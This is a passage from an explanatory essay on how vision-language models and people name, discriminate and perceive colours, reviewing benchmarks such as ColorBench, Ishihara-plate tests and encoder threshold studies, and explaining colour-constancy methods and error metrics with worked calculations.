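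The low scores of the leading 2026 models more likely reflect a faulty answer key than a real failure to name colours, since small models did far better in 2025. Yue and colleagues produced the key by finding the nearest stored colour in CIELAB, so it is itself a table of colour names, and they did not check it against human answers. They describe the result as a possible ceiling under their images and prompt, and say that without human scores they cannot claim the models are worse than people. Eight patches would also be too few to settle the question.

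### One colour, several names

In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used no answer key and let the models name colours in any words. They showed each model 957 plain colours and collected 100 answers per colour. All the models had 21 terms in common: the eleven basic ones plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. These made up about two thirds of all answers.

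Beyond the shared set, the models differed. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM used the 21 terms in more than 88% of their answers, so GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue". Qwen2.5 used them only about half the time and often answered "light blue" or "dark blue" instead. It was also less consistent. GLM4.1V used 24 names for at least one colour on all 100 attempts, whereas Qwen2.5 did this with only two. Some of this inconsistency arises because the models, in their normal settings, choose words partly at random, so it need not mean that their internal representation of the colour was unstable.

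Results on the same test varied by language. The models shared 22 colour terms in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 in Italian and in Portuguese, and 6 in French, Japanese and Korean. A term counted only if every model used it, so a single model with poor French could shrink the French list. That list has no word for green, although green was on average the most frequent colour in the French answers. The missing word is therefore not evidence that a model stops seeing green when asked in French.

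Gomez-Villa and colleagues also compared four sizes of InternVL3 that use the same vision encoder with different language models. The 21 shared terms made up 73% of answers in the smallest version, 60% in a larger one and 79% in the largest. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers in the smallest version to 3% in the second largest. If training left the four encoders much alike, the models used different words for similar visual information.

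The object also affects how a model names its colour. When the colours appeared on computer-generated objects, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 added words such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for sofas and 6% for cubes. Neither a sofa nor a cube has a usual colour, so memory colour can't explain the gap. Shading on the objects and the way people write about furniture might each explain some of it.

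These differences make it risky to score models against a fixed list of answers. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked five models to name colours around a wheel of constant lightness, and kept only the names that each model gave reliably. The five vocabularies all differed. "Red" and "teal" each appeared in only one, and one vocabulary had just four names. A coordinate table labelled a swatch with the RGB value (238, 146, 146) "red", while Qwen3-VL-4B called it "pink". That swatch is the pink chip in the calculation above, and "pink" is plainly the better word, so a test based on the table would have marked a correct answer wrong.

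The form of the answer can matter even more than the vocabulary. Frontera Del Valle showed Qwen3-VL-4B four coloured squares and asked which of six colours had appeared in a particular position. The model was right 84% of the time when the options were colour words, but only 22% of the time when the same options were given as angles on the colour wheel. Guessing would have scored 17%. Because the squares were the same, the low score reflects the model's trouble with angles, much as RDS's low naming score reflected his trouble with words.

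A naming test measures how closely a model's colour categories match those of people who speak a particular language. A close match is an achievement because the physics of light doesn't mark where green ends and blue begins. A model has to learn the boundaries from human usage, just as Parraga and Akbarinia had to fit NICE to human judgments. The match is also useful, since a person who asks a program to find the brown coat needs it to apply "brown" to the same colours they do. However, a poor match does not necessarily mean poor colour vision, as NONCAT illustrates.

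### Questions that need more than a name

Some tests require models to do something with a colour besides name it. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 1,448 multiple-choice questions in 11 tasks, and tested people on most of the tasks. The five tasks below show the range, with the best model's score on each.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Give an object's colour, or say whether a colour is present | 92% | 83% (Gemini 2 Flash, with reasoning) |
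| Choose the exact colour code of a plain image | not tested | 64% (LLaVA-OV-72B) |
| Compare colours in an image | 80% | 71% (GPT-4o, with reasoning) |
| Count the different colours | 62% | 43% (Gemini 2 Flash, with reasoning) |
| Read a number or word hidden in coloured dots | 94% | 67% (GPT-4o, with reasoning) |

The first task requires little more than a way to find the object and a table matching pixel values to colour names. A program with only eleven colour words cannot choose the exact colour code, but a program that reads the pixels would get every item right. A poor score on exact codes shows that a model has lost precise values somewhere between the image and the answer. It is not evidence that the model has replaced them with something better, such as an estimate of the surface's colour.

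A name table has more trouble comparing and counting colours, because two shades may share a name. The dot pictures resemble the plates opticians use to test for colour blindness. To read the number, a model has to group the dots by colour across the whole image and then recognise the shape they form. A single label for the picture doesn't help with this, but a program might succeed by naming the colour of each dot and passing the results to a shape reader.

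Liang and colleagues also asked the same questions about grey versions of the pictures. A model that guessed colours from the objects would do just as well, since a grey strawberry still looks like a strawberry. But on most tasks, most models did clearly worse without colour, so they must have been using it. On the counting and dot tasks, roughly half of the models did better in grey. Most of the open models scored below 30% on the dots even in colour, so many were probably close to guessing.

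The eleventh task, called "color robustness", instead tests whether a model still answers correctly when a picture's colours change. It uses 493 pictures with questions whose answers do not depend on colour, such as how many objects of some kind are present. Liang and colleagues made nine recoloured versions of each picture by shifting the hue of all or part of it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model earned credit only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B scored 86% and GPT-4o 46%.

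This stability is useful in a program that counts chairs, but it is not colour constancy, because the edits turn red things green, while a real change of lamp leaves the surfaces unchanged. A model without colour vision would have an advantage on this task because it could barely distinguish the ten versions. A high score is therefore not evidence of colour perception, and a low score might even result from using colour information.

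The ColorBench scores also date from April 2025 and say little about how well current models would do.

### From words to colours

A naming test can also run in reverse, from a word to a colour. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used a party game board with 480 coloured squares. They gave each of 325 people 15 words from a set of 100, which included "banana", "emerald" and "rage", and asked them to pick the square that best fitted each word.

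The same words were tested on 162 CLIP-type models. A model's choice for each word was the square whose embedding was most similar to the word's. A choice failed if it fell outside the area expected to contain about 95% of human choices, based on their spread. People's own choices, compared with everyone else's, failed in 11% of cases for foods and 20% for popular culture.

Several families of models did better than that on concrete things. The MobileCLIP models failed on about 4% of minerals, compared with 15% for people. On popular culture, average failure rates ranged from 19% to 41% across families. The models usually chose yellow for "banana" and orange for "pumpkin", as people did, but they usually chose green for "wheat" and pink for "ruby".

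A model can beat the average person on this test because the test rewards the most conventional answer. The test includes no picture of a banana. To succeed, a model has to know that bananas are usually yellow and which squares are yellow, so the object-colour guesser would do well if someone gave it a colour chart. Madame D, who could no longer see colours, still knew the usual colours of objects. The test measures colour knowledge well, but it does not involve the colour of any surface in view.

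The most useful part of the study is a control for models that give the same answer whatever the input. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues gave the models 16 inputs with no colour meaning: numbers, common words such as "the", invented words and random strings. By their final count, 73 models scattered their choices and 45 settled on one particular square. They group that square with the blues and say these models default to blue, but they also say it is the greyest square on the board, so "no colour" seems a fairer description. The same square was also the models' most common choice for "apple", "toad" and "rage".

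The remaining 44 models, or 27%, tended to give meaningless inputs the same strong colour. A model that defaults to blue will get "winter" right without having learned anything about winter. The failure rates given above are averages across all kinds of model, so some of the answers counted as correct may have been lucky in this way.

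## Telling colours apart without using names

Animals cannot name colours, so researchers have had to test their colour vision in other ways. According to *Seeing in colour* (Dyer, Garcia and colleagues, 2015), people a century ago often assumed that perceiving colour required a human brain. In 1914 the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch published evidence that honeybees could perceive colour.

### A blue card among greys

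Von Frisch trained bees to visit a blue card by feeding them sugar water on it. A colour-blind bee could have learned this too, by remembering the card's brightness. To test for this, he removed the sugar water and placed the blue card among grey cards of many different shades, 30 at first and later 15. The bees still distinguished the blue card from the grey ones. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014) explain in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* that bees relying on brightness would have confused the blue card with at least one grey card, because at least one would have matched it in brightness.

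Bees can also fail this test. Those trained on a red card went to the dark grey cards as well as the red one, according to BeeCraft's *How Karl von Frisch deciphered the waggle dance*. Bees' three types of receptor are most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green.

A test of colour discrimination has to make every other cue useless. Von Frisch set a blue card among grey cards that varied so widely in brightness that bees could not find the blue one by brightness alone. He could not hold brightness constant because nobody knew how bright a given blue looked to a bee. The same method suits neural networks, which have no single scale of brightness to hold constant because they can combine the red, green and blue values in any proportion.

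A system that only looked up colour names in a table would pass the bee test, because blue and grey have different names. The experiment shows that bees respond to colour, but not whether they represent the colours of surfaces.

### Numbers hidden in dots

The colour-blindness plates that Shinobu Ishihara published in 1917 apply the same principle to people. Each plate is a field of dots that vary in size and lightness. Some of the dots form a number, and ideally only their hue sets them apart from the rest. People with red-green colour deficiency tend to confuse the number's hues with those of the background. On one plate, most people see an 8, but many people with the deficiency see a 3.

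For *ColorBlindnessEval*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 500 plates showing numbers from 0 to 99, using five sets of colours sampled from Ishihara's plates. They asked nine VLMs to read the number, and repeated the question with the background dots removed. They also asked yes-or-no questions that proposed either the right number or a wrong one.

| Model | Reads the plate | Reads it without background | "Yes" to right number | "No" to wrong number |
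|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 97% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 96% | 94% | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 10% | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 8% | 97% | 55% | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 4% | 92% | 97% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 3% | 51% | 11% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 3% | 31% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 81% | 67% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 12% | 1% | 100% |
| People | 89% | 97% | not tested | not tested |

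The human scores come from 20 people who each read ten plates of each kind. No model read more than three of the same ten full plates.

The yes-or-no columns have to be read together, because a model can do well on one of them by always giving the same answer. Claude 3 Haiku said "no" to nearly every number, right or wrong, and Qwen2-VL 72B leaned almost as far towards "yes". Only the two GPT models did much better than chance on both questions combined.

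Some of the plates can also be read by lightness alone, a flaw that von Frisch's cards avoided. The models tended to do best on the first colour set, in which every background dot is the same grey-green and every dot in the number is one of two oranges. Converting the published RGB values to CIELAB gives the background a lightness of about 50 and the oranges about 58 and 60. A program could discard the colour, keep the dots lighter than 55, and read the number. This shortcut fails on the third set, where the models did worst, because the number's dots range in lightness from about 39 to 81 and the background dots from 56 to 77. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to the first set's stronger contrast, which may be right, but correct answers on that set are not evidence of colour vision.

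Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, used 25 of the original plates instead. On the 21 that contain a number for people with normal colour vision, the models' scores were:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0% |

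Hayashi and colleagues expected people to score 100% but did not test any.

GPT-4o read 90% of the original plates but only 31% of the new ones. The originals may be easier, but they are also over a century old and widely reproduced with their answers, so a model could recognise a plate and recall its number, much as the object-colour guesser does with colours. The wrong answers also suggest recall. On each of four plates where people with normal vision see no number, GPT-4o answered "74", the answer to another plate in the set. Qwen2.5-VL answered "74" on 18 of the 25 plates, and this accounted for one of its six correct answers. The prompt required a number, which would have encouraged guessing, but guesses based only on the dots would be unlikely to agree so often.

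The study was mainly meant to test whether models could answer as a person with a colour deficiency would. When told that they had a red-green deficiency, none gave the expected number more than 24% of the time. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the models cannot represent other people's colour experience. However, a person with normal vision who was told to see a 3 instead of an 8 would still see the 8, so failing this task is weak evidence about a model's own colour vision.

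### Colour, grouping or resolution

A model can fail to read a plate without being colour-blind. The orange and grey-green dots in the first colour set are about 80 ΔE apart, and even small models can name solid patches of colours that different. The model also has to group the dots and recognise the shape they form, as with the dot pictures in ColorBench. Most of the models could recognise a digit made of separate dots when nothing surrounded it, so the shape is usually not the problem.

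In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where the process fails. Their images are 900 pixels across, with dots between 4 and 15 pixels in radius. GPT-4.1 read every two-digit number shown in solid white on black, but only 34% of those shown in dots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 0.4%. Sixteen people averaged 99% on the dot images. The image classifier ResNet-50 reached 96.5% after training on 2,000 similar images, so the pictures contain enough information for a machine to solve them.

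Larger images should have helped if the models lacked resolution, but in a trial with 100 images, enlarging them to 1,300 pixels did not help GPT-4.1. Shrinking them to 300 pixels raised its score from 34% to 49%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%. Several weaker models failed at every size. Grover and colleagues compare shrinking the images to squinting, which blurs the dots into larger areas so that the viewer has less grouping to do.

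This suggests that grouping is a large part of the problem, at least for the two GPT models. Those models may still not have used colour once grouping became easier. Grover and colleagues chose their colour pairs partly by CIEDE2000 difference, which includes lightness, and then varied the lightness of individual dots at random. Blurring averages out that random variation, so if the number was lighter than its background on average, blurring would also help a colour-blind model. Testing the models on grey versions of the images, like those used with ColorBench, would help settle this.

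Grover and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 500 of their dot images. It still read none of the test plates, and its score on plain text masks fell from 80% to zero. They suspect a basic limitation of the architecture. But Hayashi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2-VL on 10,000 images of the same kind, and it read 71% of the original Ishihara plates. A related model trained on medical images instead of dot images read 57%, so the dot images may account for only part of that result. Even so, 500 examples were probably too few to support a conclusion about architecture.

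All these plate scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports much stronger results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but on visual tasks other than plate tests.

### Same, different and odd one out

A simpler test is to show a model two colours and ask whether they are the same. In *VLM's Eye Examination*, Nam, Moon and colleagues (2024) trained two older VLMs, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, to answer this question. They then paired pure red, green and blue with thousands of colours from a colour wheel and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". Both models accepted a wider range of colours as matching green than as matching red or blue. Nam and colleagues traced this to the vision encoders and contrasted it with people's high sensitivity to green light.

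The wheel itself may explain much of the result. It is based on HSV, a rearrangement of RGB in which equal steps do not look equally large. Turning 20 degrees away from pure red gives a colour difference (ΔE, 1976 formula) of 19 in one direction and 39 in the other. The same turn from pure green gives 8 and 19. A model with human-like spacing would therefore also accept a larger part of this wheel as green. People's sensitivity to green light concerns how little of it they need to see anything, not how well they can tell one green from another.

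In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) showed models grids in which one item differed from the others in colour, size or orientation, and asked which feature made it different. GPT-4o scored 89 out of 100 on these artificial grids and 48 on photographs, where several features could be correct at once. These scores combine all the features, so they do not show how well GPT-4o did on colour alone.

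In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) isolated colour by showing models three coloured marks and comparing the models' choices with human judgments. Of the 15 vision encoders tested, those trained without words or category labels did best. Only three of seven small open VLMs beat a simple guessing strategy. Eight of 23 closed models, including the smallest GPT-5 model, did better than the best encoder. Athreya and Malladi suggest that little of the grouping in the open models' encoders reaches the models' written answers. If so, judging a VLM by its answers can underestimate what its encoder represents.

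### Do colour categories need language?

An odd-one-out test can also show how a network groups colours when it can't answer in words. *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used this test to compare CLIP, which learned from images and captions, with networks trained only on vision.

Akbarinia left each network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to pick the odd one out of four pictures, which all showed the same shape but included one in a different colour. The colours were random, so the classifier learned nothing about colour categories. He then gave it sets with no correct answer. For example, two pictures had the colour being tested, one had a typical red, and one had a typical pink. If the classifier picked the pink, he counted a vote for red. He repeated the test with every pair of eight typical colours and 2,904 shapes, then compared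 the winning category for each of 209 Munsell chips with the name people give that chip.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour by RGB distance | 68% |
| Vision-only networks trained to recognise objects | up to 76% |
| CLIP's vision encoder, odd-one-out test | up to 89% |
| CLIP choosing among eight colour phrases | up to 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that colour categories are largely independent of language, although colour words help shape them as they develop. This would fit the case of RDS, the stroke patient who could group colours he struggled to name.

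The 76% is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it appears. The first method in the table, a name table with one example per word, gets within eight points of the best vision-only network. Akbarinia replies that the name table's agreement fell sharply when he counted only confident answers, while the networks' agreement barely changed. But the test also gives every network typical examples of the eight human categories. For the RGB baseline, these were averages of chips that people had given the same name, according to *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, Akbarinia's online account of the project. The experiment can therefore show that a network draws the boundaries between eight given colours roughly where people do, but not that a network without language would arrive at those categories by itself.

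The comparison between CLIP and the vision-only networks also does not isolate the effect of language. CLIP was trained with captions and on hundreds of times as many images, and either difference might have improved its score.

In a second experiment that controlled for this better, Akbarinia compared 24 networks with the same design and training images but trained for different tasks. The best agreed with people on 82% of chips and the worst on 16%, where guessing would give about 12%. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored near the top, and those trained on simple image-processing tasks, such as finding edges or removing noise, scored at the bottom. Human-like grouping therefore seems to depend on the task a network is trained for. A network with a low score may still retain colour information, since removing noise from a colour picture requires preserving its colours.

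The training images matter as well. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained on an infant's limited visual experience with networks trained on images from the web. The infant-trained networks, including one that used no language, were much worse at telling colours apart but better at telling sizes apart.

### Discrimination ellipses and a score below chance

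None of these tests measures how small a colour difference a network can detect. In people, researchers measure this by gradually changing a colour in different directions until an observer notices. In 1942 the physicist David MacAdam found that the colours people cannot tell from the starting colour fill an ellipse on a colour chart, so people notice smaller changes in some directions than in others. The size and direction of the ellipse vary across the chart.

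Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, looked for similar ellipses in more than 50 encoders. They chose 18 reference colours and used CIEDE2000 to draw the human ellipse around each. For each reference, they sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it, all within a circle whose radius was twice the ellipse's longest radius. Each encoder turned these colours into embeddings, and the 250 colours whose embeddings were most similar to the reference's formed the encoder's own region. The score is the number of colours in both the ellipse and the encoder's region, divided by the number in at least one of them.

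The best encoder, Apple's AIMv2, scored about 0.22. Ehab and colleagues conclude that human-like colour sensitivity does not emerge naturally from current training methods.

They do not report what random choice would score, but their description is enough to work it out. If an encoder picked 250 of the 500 colours at random, about half its picks, or 125, would fall inside the human ellipse. The two regions would together contain 250 + 250 − 125 = 375 different colours, so the score would be:

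125 / 375 = 0.33

The best of more than 50 encoders therefore did worse than chance. Its score of 0.22 means that only about 90 of its 250 colours were inside the ellipse. A single random selection would rarely score below 0.29, and the reported figure is an average over many selections, so bad luck does not explain the result.

A score of 0.22 is also hard to believe. A program that picked the colours closest to the reference on the chart would do far better, scoring at least 0.75 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to treat colours that people can easily distinguish from the reference as more similar to it than colours they cannot.

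More probably, the calculation differed from the description. The 500 colours may have been spread evenly over the circle, for example. Far fewer than 250 would then fall inside the ellipse, which would change both the chance level and the highest possible score.

| Sampling | Random choice | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 inside and 250 outside, as described | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Even, if the human region is a circle | 0.20 | 0.50 |
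| Even, if the ellipse is twice as long as wide | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.22 is worse than chance in the first case, barely above chance in the second and close to perfect in the third. Sampling the colours evenly would contradict the paper's statement that both regions contain the same number of colours, so this is only a guess. Until the calculation is clear, the score supports no conclusion about how closely encoders match human sensitivity.

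The ranking of the encoders is uncertain for the same reason. If the scores really are below chance, a higher score might only mean that an encoder is closer to random. Encoders trained without labels generally ranked above those trained with labels, which agrees with Athreya and Malladi's results on a different test. The maps of similarity around each reference colour are more informative. They show that the encoders are more sensitive to colour changes in some directions than in others, and that in several encoders these directions partly follow the human ellipses.

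The test compares the shape of the region but does not measure the smallest difference an encoder can register, so even a perfect score would not show that an encoder had human thresholds. An encoder's region always contains 250 colours, however large or small the differences between their embeddings. An encoder ten times as sensitive as a person would therefore get the same score as one ten times less sensitive, if both ranked the colours in the same order.

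Some of the colours the encoder received may also have differed from those in the calculation. Ehab and colleagues used strongly saturated colours at medium lightness, and an sRGB image cannot contain all of them. For example, a blue-green at the highest saturation they used would need a negative amount of red. Software usually replaces such a colour with one the format can store.

### Why discrimination is not enough

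A system has to tell colours apart before it can represent the colours of surfaces. If grey paper and brown paper under the same lamp leave it in the same state, no later step can recover the difference.

But very simple devices can tell colours apart. A colorimeter measures light through a few filters and reports the result as numbers, such as L*, a* and b*. A good one detects differences well below a ΔE of 1, which are too small for people to see. VLMs are still far less precise, and Yue and colleagues advise against using them in place of conventional camera-calibration tools for fine colour judgments. With a few lines of code, a colorimeter could find von Frisch's blue card among the greys, tell two greens apart and pick the odd colour out of a set.

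A colorimeter pointed at the grey paper under the warm lamp would give the same reading as it would for the brown paper under white light. The colorimeters that factories use on paint and cloth avoid this problem by shutting out other light and illuminating the sample with their own lamp, but a program that receives a photograph has no control over the light it was taken in.

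## Colour constancy: what it is and how it is measured

A name table cannot achieve colour constancy because it gives each pixel value only one name, and grey paper under the warm lamp produces the same pixel value as light brown paper under white light. Such cases are common. *Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024) reports that 40% to 50% of the Munsell chips used in a standard naming survey would change colour category under different lights if people had no constancy.

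### Dividing out the light

The usual way to correct for the light goes back to the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who proposed in 1902 that each of the eye's three cone types adjusts its sensitivity separately. As a calculation on pixels, von Kries scaling has three steps:

1. Estimate the strength of the light in red, green and blue.
2. Divide each pixel's red, green and blue values by the matching strengths.
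3. Multiply the results by the strengths of a reference light. For white light these are all 1, so the numbers stay as they are.

| | Grey paper, warm lamp | Brown paper, white light |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 |
| Light | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Pixel divided by light | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.35, 0.2 |
| Name | grey | brown |

A poor estimate of the light gives only a partial correction. If a program estimates the warm lamp as (1.0, 0.8, 0.6), the grey paper comes out as (0.5, 0.44, 0.33), which is still brownish.

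Even a perfect estimate of the light leaves some error, because one multiplier per channel only approximates how a new light changes a whole spectrum. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) rendered thousands of scenes from full spectra and divided each image by its exact light. The median error in the object's colour was 2.9 ΔE.

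### Where an estimate of the light can come from

One simple method averages all the pixels in the picture. It relies on the grey-world assumption that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey, so any tint in the average must come from the light. Under the warm lamp, surfaces that average (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce an average pixel of (0.5, 0.35, 0.2), which has the same proportions as the lamp's light.

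The method fails in a field of grass. Suppose the surfaces there average (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the light is white. The program estimates that the light is green, with relative strengths (0.6, 1.0, 0.4). Its correction then changes the values for a grey stone from (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.75), which is violet.

An average score can hide this failure. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, tested the grey-world method on a virtual landscape full of grass and trees. On a scale where 0% is no constancy and 100% is perfect constancy, the method scored about 120% under green and yellow lights and below 15% under blue and red ones. These scores gave a respectable average even though the method was not tracking the surfaces.

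Another method assumes the brightest patch is white, as the corrected name table did earlier. It has trouble with yellow books and with pale objects close to the camera. In Flachot and colleagues' scenes, the brightest pixels often lay on the object whose colour the method had to judge. The method then divides the object's colour by itself and gets white, whatever the colour was.

A neural network can instead learn from photographs paired with the true colour of the light. It can use any pattern that improves its estimates, but the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Different cameras record both the scene and the light differently, so a method trained on one camera can fail badly on another, according to *Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* (2016). Changes in brightness can also cause errors. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy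 through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* tested several networks on rendered scenes in which the light changed in brightness but not in colour, and their estimates of its colour shifted.

All these methods struggle when a single colour fills the picture. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFE* that a red surface under white light produces the same image as a white surface under red light.

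Memory colour could help a viewer work out the lighting, since a familiar object such as a banana that looks greenish suggests a greenish light. The object-colour guesser instead uses memory colour in place of the colour in the image. In people, however, familiar objects have only a small effect on constancy, according to *Chromatic adaptation from achromatic stimuli with implied color*. People may get more help from how brightness varies across the colours in a scene, which also changes with the light. In the experiments in *Human color constancy based on the geometry of color distributions*, people's judgments of what was white largely matched a model based on this cue.

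### Measuring error in the estimated light

Computer vision researchers usually score a method by how well it estimates the light. They treat the true light and the estimate as arrows in a space with red, green and blue axes, and measure the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (e · ê) / (|e| |ê|)

Here e is the true light and ê is the estimate. For the warm lamp, e = (1, 0.7, 0.4), and a program that assumes white light uses ê = (1, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching strengths and adding the results gives 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1. The lengths of the arrows are √1.65 = 1.28 and √3 = 1.73. So cos θ is 2.1 / (1.28 × 1.73) = 0.94, and θ is about 19°.

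The angle does not depend on overall brightness. An estimate of (2, 1.4, 0.8) would have an error of 0°, since it is the same colour of light at twice the strength.

Photographers measure the true colour of the light by placing a colour chart in the scene and reading its grey patches. The widely used Gehler set has 568 such photographs from two cameras, according to *GCC* (2025). The table gives average errors on that set and on two harder ones. The figures for the first two sets come from Lee and colleagues, and those for the third from *Multi-illuminant Color Constancy via Multi-scale Illuminant Estimation and Fusion* (2025).

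| Photographs | Brightest patch | Grey world | Best learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehler set, ordinary scenes | 7.55° | 6.36° | 1.35° |
| PolyU set, scenes of nearly one colour | 5.99° | 6.78° | 1.94° |
| LSMI set, several lights at once (Galaxy phone) | 12.12° | 4.67° | 1.96° |

The 1.35° error came from C4, a 2020 network that still led Lee and colleagues' comparison in August 2026. But the ranking depends partly on the testing procedure. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* reports an error of 1.58° for C4 on the same photographs, so a difference of a tenth or two of a degree between papers means little. That paper's own best results are 1.52° on the Gehler set and 1.30° on another set, Cube+. Unfamiliar cameras make the task somewhat harder. A network trained without images from Cube+'s camera had an error of 1.87° in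 *Cross-Camera Convolutional Color Constancy* (2020).

These are small errors. A program that estimated the warm lamp's blue strength as 0.43 instead of 0.40 would be off by about 1.3°. After division, the grey paper would come out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.47), roughly 3 ΔE from a true grey. A person could see the difference with the two greys side by side but would still call the paper grey.

Two estimates of the light with the same angular error can leave different errors in the corrected picture. *RL-AWB* (2026) therefore also reports the reproduction error, which is how far a white surface is from white after correction. If a program takes the warm lamp's blue strength to be 0.5, its estimate of the light is off by 4.1°, but the corrected white is off by 5.8°, because the correction divides each channel by its estimated strength, which magnifies mistakes in the weakest channel.

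A low error is impressive only if the lights vary. A program that always gave the average light of its training photographs would do well on a set taken mostly at midday, and Lee and colleagues do not list such a baseline. The scores also measure only how well a program estimates the light, which it could do perfectly without ever judging the colour of an object.

### Measuring how steadily people judge surfaces

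Researchers who study people more often measure how stable a surface's judged colour is. Suppose someone memorises the grey paper under white light and then has to find it among many sheets under the warm lamp. With perfect constancy, she picks the grey sheet, although the light it sends has moved from (0, 0) to about (5, 23) in the a* and b* coordinates of CIELAB. With no constancy, she picks a bluish sheet that now sends the same neutral light as the grey one did before. The constancy index is the fraction of the distance she covers between these two choices:

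constancy index = |T − M| / |T − R|

T is the choice that shows no constancy, R is the correct surface, and M is the observer's choice. If the sheet she chooses sends light at (4, 18.4), M is 80% of the way from T to R, so the index is 80%.

Published values for colour constancy in people range from about 15% to 80%, and much of this variation comes from the task. In many low-scoring experiments, people matched flat patches on a screen that simulated two lights side by side, so their eyes could not adapt fully to either. The instructions also matter. Gegenfurtner and colleagues note that people show less constancy when asked to make two patches look the same than when asked to make them look cut from the same paper. Matching appearance is a different task from matching surface colour, so the two answers can differ without either being wrong.

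Gegenfurtner and colleagues wanted a task closer to everyday life. They asked 16 people to bring in a familiar coloured object, such as a scarf, and took it away. Each person then chose the object's colour from memory among 1,600 Munsell chips in an ordinary office. Plain daylight lit the room in one session, and one of four coloured filters covered the window in each of the others. The chip each person chose in plain daylight counted as the correct answer for their other sessions.

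The mean index was 93.9% and the median was 99.2%. People chose the correct chip or an immediate neighbour in nine cases out of ten. Their average error was 5.5 ΔE, about what imperfect memory would produce even if the light had not changed.

Part of the gap between this result and earlier ones comes from how the index is calculated. Many studies, including Flachot and colleagues', use 1 minus the size of the miss divided by the size of the shift caused by the light. Someone with perfect constancy but ordinary memory might miss by 5 ΔE when the light shifts colours by 24, and so score only 1 − 5/24 = 79%. Gegenfurtner and colleagues used the Brunswik ratio, which counts only movement along the line from T to R, so random misses tend to cancel out. When they simulated a person with perfect constancy and normal memory, the ratio averaged close to 100% and the stricter index close to 80%, which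 is roughly the maximum that earlier studies had found.

The Brunswik ratio has the opposite weakness. A choice can lie far to one side of the line and still score 100%, so reports of a machine's score should also give the size of its errors in ΔE.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also checked whether metamers, surfaces that match under one light and differ under another, severely limit colour constancy. Among 11,302 measured surfaces, they found on average fewer than six metamers for each object's colour. The information lost by using only three sensors therefore seems to limit constancy little for ordinary surfaces under lights like these.

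### Steady surfaces and poor estimates of the light

People recognise surface colours reliably when the light changes. But when researchers ask the same people to judge the colour of the light, their answers are variable and often inaccurate, according to the studies that Heidari-Gorji and colleagues review. This suggests that people may not recognise surface colours by first working out the colour of the light and then correcting for it.

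One explanation is that vision relies on comparisons between surfaces. In every channel, the grey paper's pixel value is half that of a white sheet beside it, under both the warm lamp and white light. A visual system that stored these ratios would have a stable description of the paper without any information about the lamp.

However, ratios alone do not show that the paper is grey, because light brown paper beside a pale orange sheet could produce the same ratios. A reference point is also needed, such as an assumption that the palest surface is white, which serves much the same purpose as an estimate of the lamp's light. People may also use an estimate that they cannot report, much as RDS, the stroke patient, could group colours he struggled to name.

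Difficulty in noticing a change of light may be a by-product of good colour constancy. *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour Constancy Is Optimised* measured how well people notice such changes by showing them a scene and then asking which of two further views had the same lighting. According to Flachot and colleagues' summary of this work, people notice changes between blue and yellow light less readily than changes between red and green. Daylight varies mostly between blue and yellow, so vision may compensate best for those changes.

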